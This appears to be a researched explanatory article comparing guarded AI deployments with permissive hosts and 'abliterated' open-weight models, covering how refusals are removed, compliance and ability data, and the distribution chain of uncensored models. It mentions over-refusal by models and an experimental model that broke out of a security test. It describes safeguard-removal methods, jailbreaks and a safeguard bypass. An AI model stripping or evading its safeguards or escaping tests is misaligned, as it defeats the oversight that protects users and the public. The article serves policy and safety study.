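# How permissive AI platforms differ in risk from guarded frontier deployments

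## Where safeguards sit in guarded and permissive deployments

A large language model is a program that answers a request with text, code or, in newer systems, a series of actions on a computer. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Some companies keep the weights private. Their customers send requests through an app or an API (a way for one program to call another), and the company can screen both the requests and the model's outputs. Other companies publish the weights, after which anyone with the necessary hardware can run the model.

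In a guarded deployment, users can reach a model only through an operator that adds filters, monitoring and account controls to the model's own refusals. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with the hardware can run, alter and copy it. A permissive platform is a service, repository or application that offers models with few or no safeguards, or leaves the safeguards to the customer. Such platforms usually depend on open-weight models, but an operator can also apply strict filters to an open-weight model.

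The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to the full release of weights, training data and code. Only the most open end of that range is strictly open source. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without training code, so "open-weight" describes them more accurately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the boundary that matters at the point where the weights become downloadable. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down.

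### Layers inside the model

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, for example by removing material on dangerous pathogens before training begins. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest phase of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Several research groups have used filtering to greatly reduce what models knew about biological risks, but one filter tried on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best for removing knowledge of a whole scientific field, and poorly for changing behaviors such as toxicity or readiness to refuse. It is unclear how well it works for hacking, since attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge.

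The next safeguard, refusal training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The refusals are stored in the model's weights, so every copy has them, but someone with a copy can also remove them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected data, can add or remove refusals. Abliteration removes them by editing the weights directly, without retraining. A modified model is one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed or weakened. Such models are usually labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Researchers measure the change by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Closed services can also be affected, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download. Casper and colleagues point to studies that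 weakened safeguards this way.

### Layers around the model

Whoever runs a model for others can also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. These instructions might limit a shop's assistant to questions about orders, or rule out certain topics. They are a weak safeguard because whoever runs the model writes them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its system prompts and does not consider their disclosure a security risk.

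System-level safeguards are protections outside the weights. The most elaborate are classifiers, which are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the main model, that screen requests and answers during a conversation and can stop the main model from replying. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented case. Anthropic has published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop. The list sorts requests into four bands because most cybersecurity skills are dual use, meaning that the same scan finds a vulnerability for a defender or an attacker.

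*Prohibited use* covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware and other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, stealing data, or evading antivirus software. The classifiers should block all of it, even though defenders routinely do some of these things. *High-risk dual use* is largely the daily work of professional testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. It includes writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Honest and criminal requests in this category can look identical because the difference lies in who is asking and under what authority. Anthropic blocks this category as well, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

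*Low-risk dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through but still block a large fraction. *Benign use*, which should be allowed, covers secure coding, debugging, installing patches, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. The scheme excludes some activities, including scams without malware, captcha solving and cryptocurrency wallet theft. Separate classifiers handle some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

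Anthropic's safeguards block requests to find flaws that others miss, but often allow requests to find flaws that others also find. This distinction rests on uplift, which is how much using a model increases a person's chance of success, speed or scale. Anthropic wants to withhold only what an attacker could not get elsewhere. But classifiers make mistakes, so the company knowingly blocks some harmless requests that fall close to the line. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocked requests go to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions.

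An outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful single-turn requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards), and the model complied with none. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, the kind that opens a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them out. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

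The margin has since shrunk. Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and exploit writing remain blocked.

Account monitoring looks for misuse that a single exchange may not reveal. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. Operators can also ban accounts. People still get around these controls, however. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) catalogued 513 open-source projects for freeloading on 64 model services.

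Trusted access gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the operator has checked. This helps because classifiers are worst at judging who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted, and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through verification programmes.

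The remaining layer is the power to patch or withdraw a model. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and service resumed on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

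The bypass probably carried little marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline such as web search or models already available. In one case the technique had produced code demonstrating an exploit, but every other model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Still, access could be shut off for every user at once, and the shutoff left all lawful users without access for nearly three weeks.

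### Four arrangements

An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. It may not have developed any of the models, and it decides for itself how much to screen. A permissive host is an inference provider that screens little or nothing, and it may also offer modified models. The table compares both with a developer's own guarded service and a modified model on a private machine. It shows the typical case, though individual companies differ.

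| Layer | Guarded service from the developer | Unmodified open-weight model at an inference provider | Permissive host | Modified model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, if the developer filtered | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless later training restored the knowledge | Remains, unless later training restored the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Remains | Remains | Remains only in unmodified models | Gone or weakened |
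| Operator's instructions | Developer and business customer write them | Provider or customer writes them | Customer or user writes them | User writes them |
| Classifiers | Developer runs them | Present if provider or customer adds them | Few or none | None, unless the user installs them |
| Account monitoring and bans | Yes | Up to the provider | Little or none | None |
| Trusted access | Developer can require it | Provider can require it, but the weights are public anyway | None | None |
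| Patch or withdrawal | Developer, for all users at once | Provider, on its own machines only | Host, on its own machines only | User alone |
| Who can switch safeguards off | Developer | Provider, and the customer for optional filters | Host, customer or both | User |

An unmodified open-weight model hosted by an ordinary provider keeps its built-in refusals, and a conscientious provider can add nearly every safeguard a developer would use. But the provider cannot hold users to those safeguards, because a user it bans can run the same weights through another host or on their own hardware.

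### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing it. Casper and colleagues record over 3 million downloads of that model a month.

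Repositories such as Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But this doesn't delete copies on private disks or other sites, or stop redistributors, who repackage other people's modified models in formats that run on ordinary hardware. A developer can also publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and products already built on the old version keep its flaws.

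So a decision to publish a model's weights has to be safe even against tampering methods that nobody has invented yet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this that developers should tie release to concrete safety tests and should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. Keeping weights private, however, only works if they are secure from theft. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could strip its safeguards too, and would start from a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

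### Safety as an option

Safety is "opt-in" when protection exists only if the operator or customer chooses to add it. This is common even at large companies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, lists a free OpenAI service that developers can use to check text and images for harmful content, and OpenAI safety guidance that the platform does not enforce. Google suggests that customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for models, use its Gemini model to moderate their own traffic. Vertex also runs one filter at platform level, which checks for suspected child sexual abuse material in images, but not text, sent to Claude models. Guarded services offer these options in addition to compulsory safeguards, but on a permissive host or a private machine, the only other protection may be whatever refusal behavior remains in the model's weights.

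A company can keep a model's weights private and still set permissive rules for its use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has no classifiers that block cybersecurity requests, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about equal to it on short hacking tasks. The main difference between the two is that Anthropic could add a classifier to Opus 4.6 or close an abuser's account, while GLM's developer can't do either for downloaded copies.

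Operators can also add safeguards to open-weight models, because ready-made filters can be wrapped around any model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), itself a configurable filtering platform, cites several, including Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. Newer filters adapt to the operator's own rules. Shieldstral, one of the safety models tested in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), takes the operator's whole written policy as an instruction and scores each post against it. Because the operator can easily remove such a filter, it can restrain only the operator's users.

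### What open weights are good for

The clearest benefit is privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data back to the developer. Lower cost is another. AISI priced one long run of a simulated network attack at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. No provider can alter or retire a downloaded copy, a protection that Fable 5's customers lacked in June 2026. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but published weights let people with far smaller budgets adapt one to a neglected language or to medical note-taking.

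Research also depends on open-weight models. Some safety work, including part of AISI's, needs direct access to the weights, and outside scientists can look for flaws without the developer's permission. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then used a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic lists malware analysis as a benign use, so those refusals were false positives even by a cautious developer's standard.

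## What removing safeguards does to a model

Refusal training comes after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, so it leaves most of that knowledge intact. Someone who removes the refusals therefore only has to undo a small part of the model's behaviour, without teaching it anything.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that the part of a model that controls refusal is small and removable. While a model works on a request, it keeps its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the researchers found a single pattern in those results that controlled refusal. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For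 example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by building it into the weights.

In some models, the system prompt still reduced compliance with harmful requests after the safeguards were removed. An edited Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters complied with 80% of 159 harmful requests, but with only 23% when it received its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The prompt made little difference for a Qwen model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

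The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct patterns rather than a single one. Suppressing one pattern left other components of refusal in place. Research summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, suggests that models also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

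Removal of safeguards is often incomplete. For *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made 42 modified versions of ten open-weight models and gave each version and each original 972 harmful requests. The originals refused 80% on average, and the modified versions refused 32%. Eight modified versions of five of the same originals, published by other people, refused only 6%. Newer models were not consistently harder to modify. After the same kinds of edit, the newer of two OLMo models kept far more of its refusals than its predecessor, while the newer of two Mistral models kept no more.

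### Compliance before and after

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) studied modified models that people download. A search of Hugging Face for words that suggest weakened safeguards found 8,608 repositories (pages that each usually hold one model) out of more than 2 million. Because the count is based on labels and the search terms included words like "roleplay", some of these models may never have lost any safeguards.

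Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models, chosen to cover the main families and sizes that run on high-end consumer hardware, along with five unmodified ones. Each received 50 unsafe requests. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. The unmodified average includes one outlier, a Qwen model that another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. That model complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%.

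Size made no consistent difference to compliance. A modified model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, above many larger ones, and the second-place model was a compressed version, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Model family mattered somewhat more. The most compliant models derived from Qwen, GLM and Mistral, while those based on Llama were among the least compliant. The unmodified Qwen models refused even more often than the original Llama, yet some of their modified versions ranked near the top, so strong refusal training in the original Llama does not easily explain the difference. Sokhansanj suspects that technique and training data matter more than scale.

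How much compliance rose depended heavily on the type of request. For harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, it rose from about zero to more than 75%. It rose least for biased or discriminatory content, perhaps because the people who modify models care less about unlocking it. These comparisons are rough because the harmful-instructions category contains only three requests.

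Some of the 50 requests were also "unsafe" only under Chinese regulations, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The 80% average therefore includes both political speech that is lawful in many countries and help with crime. Such an average can vary widely depending on which requests are tested. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of requests related to trafficking and 85.7% of those related to surveillance.

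### What a compliance rate measures

Sokhansanj used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the answers into six categories. Partial and full compliance both counted as compliance, while nonsense and error messages counted as non-compliance. He chose GPT-5 after comparing five models' classifications with his own on 300 answers. On whether an answer was compliant, GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 only 68.3%.

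The choice of grader probably explains why two figures from this study are in circulation. An earlier preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a DeepSeek model as the grader and put the modified models' average at 74.1%. In the later comparison, that grader agreed with Sokhansanj 89% of the time. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) still quotes the lower figure. Even GPT-5's near-perfect score measures only agreement with one person's judgement.

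A bigger limitation is that nobody checked whether the answers were right, so confident but wrong instructions score the same as instructions that work. Under the preprint's definition, partial compliance can mean a few vague sentences with no real guidance.

A model can comply with a request without giving a harmful answer. In the main part of Young's 2026 study, a second evaluator judged only 75% of the modified models' non-refusals to be harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also reports that models often gave safe answers without refusing. In that study, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model often became more compliant but less harmful during fine-tuning.

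### The cost in ability

Sokhansanj concludes that removing a model's safeguards doesn't have to make it less capable, but his evidence is thin. The modified models returned errors in 0.6% of cases and nonsense in 2.6%. These low rates suggest that the models still write fluently, but a model can do that and still have become worse at mathematics.

A modified version of Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, gives a better idea of what an ordinary user gets. In a 2026 test it scored 83.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, against 84.4% for the original, a difference that may be noise. The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, whose questions have popular but wrong answers (one asks whether juice fasts detoxify the body). Its score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another.

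Arditi and colleagues had also found a drop on TruthfulQA, for unclear reasons. The questions may be close to topics that models refuse to discuss, or the edit may make a model more agreeable and so more likely to repeat common misconceptions. The publisher of the modified Qwen model described the edit as crude, so a more careful one might have reduced performance less.

Other tests of factual knowledge also show little damage. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) suppressed refusal in six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The largest change in MMLU score was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%. The other five models' scores changed by less than a percentage point, mostly upwards.

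Reasoning seems more fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) covers four models that work through problems step by step. With two exceptions, their scores on three hard benchmarks fell after safeguards were removed, typically by 5–30% of the original score. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) found that the effect on grade-school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. Each step in a calculation depends on the one before, so a small early error can make the final answer wrong.

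How much ability a model loses depends largely on how carefully someone makes the edit. Across the 42 modified models in Young's 2026 study, the average score on five ability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Young also tried an adjusted form of one edit on a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. It removed about 20 points more refusal than the standard form, but the model lost 21 points of average ability and 53 points on one coding test. Models can refuse less without a heavier loss of ability, though. Four of the eight published models refused less than the best version Young had made from the same original, and their average ability stayed within a point of that original's.

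Small models may be easier to damage because they have fewer parameters to store everything they do, but the evidence is weak. Young's 2025 comparison, which found a loss of 18.8 points, covered only models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but it also used older tools. The worst result in the 2026 study came from one of the largest models. Size much more clearly affects what a model can do once its refusals are gone.

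### Willingness and ability

Suppose that a model refuses a certain kind of request at rate *r*, and that it succeeds at rate *c* when it tries. The chance that one request succeeds is then:

(1 − *r*) × *c*

Removing refusals lowers *r* towards zero. It doesn't add knowledge or skill, so *c* should stay about the same unless the edit damages the model. Compliance rates like Sokhansanj's estimate 1 − *r* but don't measure *c*.

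Suppose a capable model refuses nine requests in ten and succeeds at 80% of those it attempts. The chance that a given request succeeds is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. A weaker model that never refuses but succeeds only 30% of the time would be more useful to a wrongdoer. If someone removes the capable model's refusals, its chance of success rises to 80%. But on a task that neither model can do, the chance is zero even if neither refuses.

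In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of a Qwen coding model to introduce a common database vulnerability into safe code, a task that can produce training data for software that detects such flaws. The table shows their results on 20 web applications, with three attempts at each.

| Parameters | Refusals before removal | Success before removal | Success after removal |
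|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 88% |

With safeguards in place, the smallest of the three models was the most useful for this task and the largest was useless. After the safeguards were removed, the two larger models succeeded about nine times in ten, while the smallest, which had not refused before, did no better. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and only added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

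The figures for the middle model fit the formula. It refused 73% of the requests and succeeded in about 81% of its attempts, which gives 0.27 × 0.81, or roughly 22% of all requests. After its safeguards were removed, its success rate was 90% instead of the expected 81%, but the unmodified model had made only 16 attempts, so chance could explain the gap.

Refusal also depended on the code. On a set of shorter programs, the same model refused only 5% of the time and succeeded in 94% of cases before any modification, so removing its safeguards could add almost nothing. Removing safeguards makes the most difference when a model is capable of a task but refuses to do it.

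The formula assumes that the requests a model refuses are no harder than those it attempts. If they are harder, removal will help less than *c* suggests. The formula also describes a single request, and people can try again. If each try has an 8% chance of success, ten independent tries have about a 57% chance of at least one success. But tries often aren't independent. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, refused every request in all three rounds. In a guarded deployment, account monitoring may also stop people before they can make many tries.

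On longer tasks, where a model uses software tools and takes many steps by itself, lack of ability often limits it more than safeguards do. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), who work for the security start-up Superagent, compared original and modified versions of two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. They tested the models on exploiting known flaws in web applications (78 tasks) and triggering known flaws in other software (120 tasks). The original DeepSeek model solved 17 of the web tasks and 17 of the others, while the modified version solved 14 and 19. Both GLM versions solved 23 web tasks, but the modified version solved 36 of the other tasks and the original 22. In each of the four comparisons, 65–78% of the tasks were solved by neither version.

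Only the GLM gain was statistically significant, and a change in one result would have made it insignificant. When outside companies hosted the original and modified GLM models, the original succeeded on 69 of the same 120 tasks and the modified version on 56. An AI reviewer found no refusals in the runs where an original model failed and its modified version succeeded. The reviewer saw only excerpts and could have missed some, but there is little sign here that refusals held the original models back.

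Modifying a model can also change more than its refusals. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), a less restricted version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 succeeded at 14.0% of security tasks, against 0.7% for the original. The original had not refused the work, and the less restricted version was also better at ordinary programming, so *c* in the formula had changed. It can also change for the worse, as it did for a modified Llama 3.1 in the same study. All the model families still failed the hard tasks, which included proving that a flaw could be triggered and checking that a patch worked.

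## How modified models are made, copied and sold

Most people who use a model without refusals use one that someone else modified. Typically one person edits an open-weight model and publishes the result, and another compresses it to run on an ordinary computer. Someone else then builds an application around it or sells access by subscription. These people mostly work separately, and many are hobbyists.

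*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed account of this chain. It covers models on Hugging Face and applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, from January 2024 to early March 2026.

### How the researchers counted

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything published by 15 known prolific makers. They found 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false hits. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original modified models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, 547 were merges, which blend a modified model with another, and 178 were datasets.

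The search missed any modified model whose page used none of the search terms, and it didn't cover private repositories or other sites, such as China's ModelScope, so the real totals could be higher. It also covered the 15 known makers more thoroughly than other makers, which probably exaggerates how much of the supply comes from a few accounts.

GPT-5's mistakes are harder to account for, because it made a single pass and nobody checked a sample of its decisions. In Sokhansanj's study, it nearly always agreed with a human about whether an answer complied with a request. But telling an original from a copy is a different task, which depends on what the publisher wrote on the page. Even modest errors would change the ratio of copies to originals, which is 2.4 in the study but would be 2.8 if 400 of the supposed originals were really copies. The researchers also relied on publishers' descriptions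 and did not test whether the models had stopped refusing requests.

Other counts differ because they cover different things. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories. In a 2025 study of criminal use, Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000 models by another method. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the label "abliterated" alone, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

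### The makers

At least 1,055 accounts published a modified model of their own, and 61% of them published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals. One prolific account, with 192 originals, works mainly from Chinese models. Another covered 72 model families in 79 days, and a third account has been fine-tuning models since January 2024 to make them refuse less.

Until late 2025, abliteration required programming skill and a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates the process. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. No model from October 2025 carried the tool's label, but 132 from November did, more than half of that month's total.

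The number of makers also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. People who used the tool made 4.6 models each on average, and about half stopped after one, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning instead.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, and the remaining 155 or so a month still well exceeded the earlier 89. Some of the remaining models may also have been made with the tool, since 17% of all originals carry a general "abliterated" label with no tool named and 21% give no method. Production may also have been rising before November, which a 22-month average would hide.

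For a wrongdoer who can choose freely, the best available model matters much more than the number of alternatives, so more models do not necessarily mean more risk. A monthly count gives the same weight to the twentieth version of an old, weak model as to the first modified version of a strong new one.

Weidmann's motives are partly political. He told WYSU that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI models may say, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He likens models to search engines and sees criminal use as a consequence of models being tools. He is working to keep his own tool available in case sites like Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

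### Which models people modify

On Hugging Face, 57% of modified models derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. The rest come from other countries or have no traceable origin. Meta's Llama accounts for about half of the Western group and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of the Chinese group, so each family accounts for roughly 30% of the total.

The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43% and 51%. The researchers attribute the rise to availability, as Qwen became one of the most widely used open-weight families. The choices of individual makers support this explanation. The maker of the 192 originals took 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two other leading makers took 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. Makers seem to modify whatever is popular and good at the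 time, and many would probably switch to another country's models if one country's developers stopped publishing weights.

Models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, the sizes that run most easily on a laptop or home graphics card, make up 41% of the repositories. Much of the supply is therefore far weaker than the large models that commercial hosts sell.

### The redistributors

A newly modified model is often too large for a home computer, or in a format that the usual programs for running models can't open. Redistributors fix these problems by compressing the weights and converting the files. They don't try to change which requests the model refuses.

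At least 1,011 accounts redistribute modified models. Only 24% of makers also redistribute, and the researchers saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take what makers have published. Redistribution is much more concentrated than model-making, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all copies. The table shows the five largest redistributors.

| Redistributor | Copies of modified models | Share of all such copies | Modified models as a share of its own output |
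|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described team with a public request page | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Account that picked models by words such as "uncensored" | 936 | 11% | 74% |
| Student who converts models in bulk | 364 | 4% | 6% |
| Community that converts models for Apple computers | 218 | 3% | 45% |
| Three-person conversion service | 127 | 2% | Low |

The last column is only a rough guide. The student has converted more than 26,000 models, so 364 is about 1.4% of the total, not 6%. Still, the five clearly differ in purpose. The second account sought out modified models, while the student and the three-person service convert almost anything, including modified models.

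The largest redistributor makes some of its copies on request. Its request page has about 3,000 discussions, in which people ask for particular models in a format they can use, so copying depends on what users want as well as on what makers release. Originals averaged 2.4 copies each, but the 192 from the most prolific maker led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. All the other originals averaged about two.

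*Uncensored Open-weight Models* calls redistribution the "persistence layer" because taking down an original leaves copies in place under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. The second-largest redistributor has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. The researchers say that its 936 copies survive elsewhere as further copies. This is likely for the popular ones, but the researchers stopped collecting data before the account disappeared, so they could not measure how many survived.

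### From copies to applications

To find out what people build with these models, the researchers searched GitHub for names of modified models and related terms. Of the 44,705 candidates they found, 1,643 were applications that use a modified model, recommend one or have one as the default. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off results for some common Chinese and Japanese terms, so the count of applications in those languages is probably too low.

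Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated tool caused the surge in new models. Uploads to Hugging Face, including copies, peaked only in early 2026. The researchers therefore think ease of installation drove the growth in applications.

The main evidence concerns Ollama, a program that lets developers download and start a model from its own registry with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One family of modified models powers 499 applications, or 30% of the total, mainly because the registry carries it by default, so a developer in a hurry has little reason to compare thousands of alternatives.

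The timing is weaker evidence than the registry figures. Applications built on ordinary models may have multiplied over the same months, as AI tools made programming easier. Without figures for those applications, it is hard to tell how much of the growth is specific to modified models. But the concentration on a single family is hard to explain by supply, since makers had published thousands of others.

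### What the applications do

General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and programs that process documents each make up 16%. The rest include coding tools, 76 applications for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual stories. About 110 applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use a modified model through a bot.

The researchers judged 411 applications, or 25%, to be explicitly malicious. This category covers tools for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and any that produce content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The last criterion is broad, so the 25% includes more than criminal tools. Only nine applications are dedicated malware generators, and 257 are cybersecurity tools. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would belong to other groups, such as chatbots.

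The researchers classed the remaining 1,232 applications, or 75%, as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve both lawful and harmful purposes. They classed none as harmless, although some of the document-processing programs may only summarise files. They argue that each developer deliberately chose a model without safeguards. Yet they also found that developers tend to use whatever is easiest to install, so some may have picked the registry's default without caring whether it refuses requests.

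The number of applications is little guide to how much people use them. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like. The sexual role-play and story applications averaged 3.7, which suggests that many are small personal projects. Attention is concentrated here too, since only 109 applications use models by the maker of the 192 originals, but they have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. Many of the more popular ones are Chinese-language chatbots.

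One GitHub user maintains both a hacking assistant, with 201 stars, and a malware generator, with 25. Both run on the same older modified model, which the user did not modify further. The instructions, software connections and interface around the model make the tools malicious. The researchers therefore think applications reveal more about misuse than models do, since the same weights can be used in both a fantasy game and a malware generator.

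### Venice.ai

A modified model is free to use on a laptop, but the laptop limits the model's size. Commercial hosts run larger models on their own hardware and charge for access.

Venice.ai sells 144 models for text, images, video and audio. The catalogue includes mainstream closed models, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, and others that Venice advertises as uncensored. Venice cannot remove the closed models' refusals, so customers who want fewer refusals have to choose one of the uncensored models.

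Venice commissioned the maker of the model family that powers 30% of the GitHub applications to modify a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The modified model's reported refusal rate is 2.2%, though such figures depend heavily on which requests the tester chose. Venice's standard uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a role-play version costs $0.50. The company also sells image models for sexual content and a GLM model modified with Weidmann's tool.

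The commissioned model soon spread beyond Venice. Redistributors, including two of the three largest, published 73 copies of it, which anyone can run without paying or having an account. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either Venice's API or this model, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot once sold to criminals. The study reports only the combined number, so it is unclear how many of these repositories Venice could cut off by closing API accounts.

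### Abliteration.ai

The Palo Alto start-up behind abliteration.ai, founded in 2025, specialises in modified models. In August 2026 it launched one based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and promoted it for work that other models refuse, including "offensive cyber", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The model seems to be aimed partly at developers annoyed by refusals from mainstream models such as Fable 5, which turned down many harmless requests after its launch in June.

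On October 23, Abliteration followed with a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Wright (2026) noted in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that the launch came days after researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. The company said the model was for "product owners and defenders", but attackers can buy it too.

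It is unclear whether the modification helps either group much. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no clear benefit on hacking tasks from a modified DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though they may not have tested the version that abliteration.ai sells.

Unlike Venice, which offers its commissioned model for download, the company does not let customers download its modified GLM-5.3. It could therefore apply all the safeguards of a guarded deployment, but it leaves most of them to the customer. The company writes in its documentation page *What is abliteration* that "governance is opt-in" and "the base inference is unrestricted."

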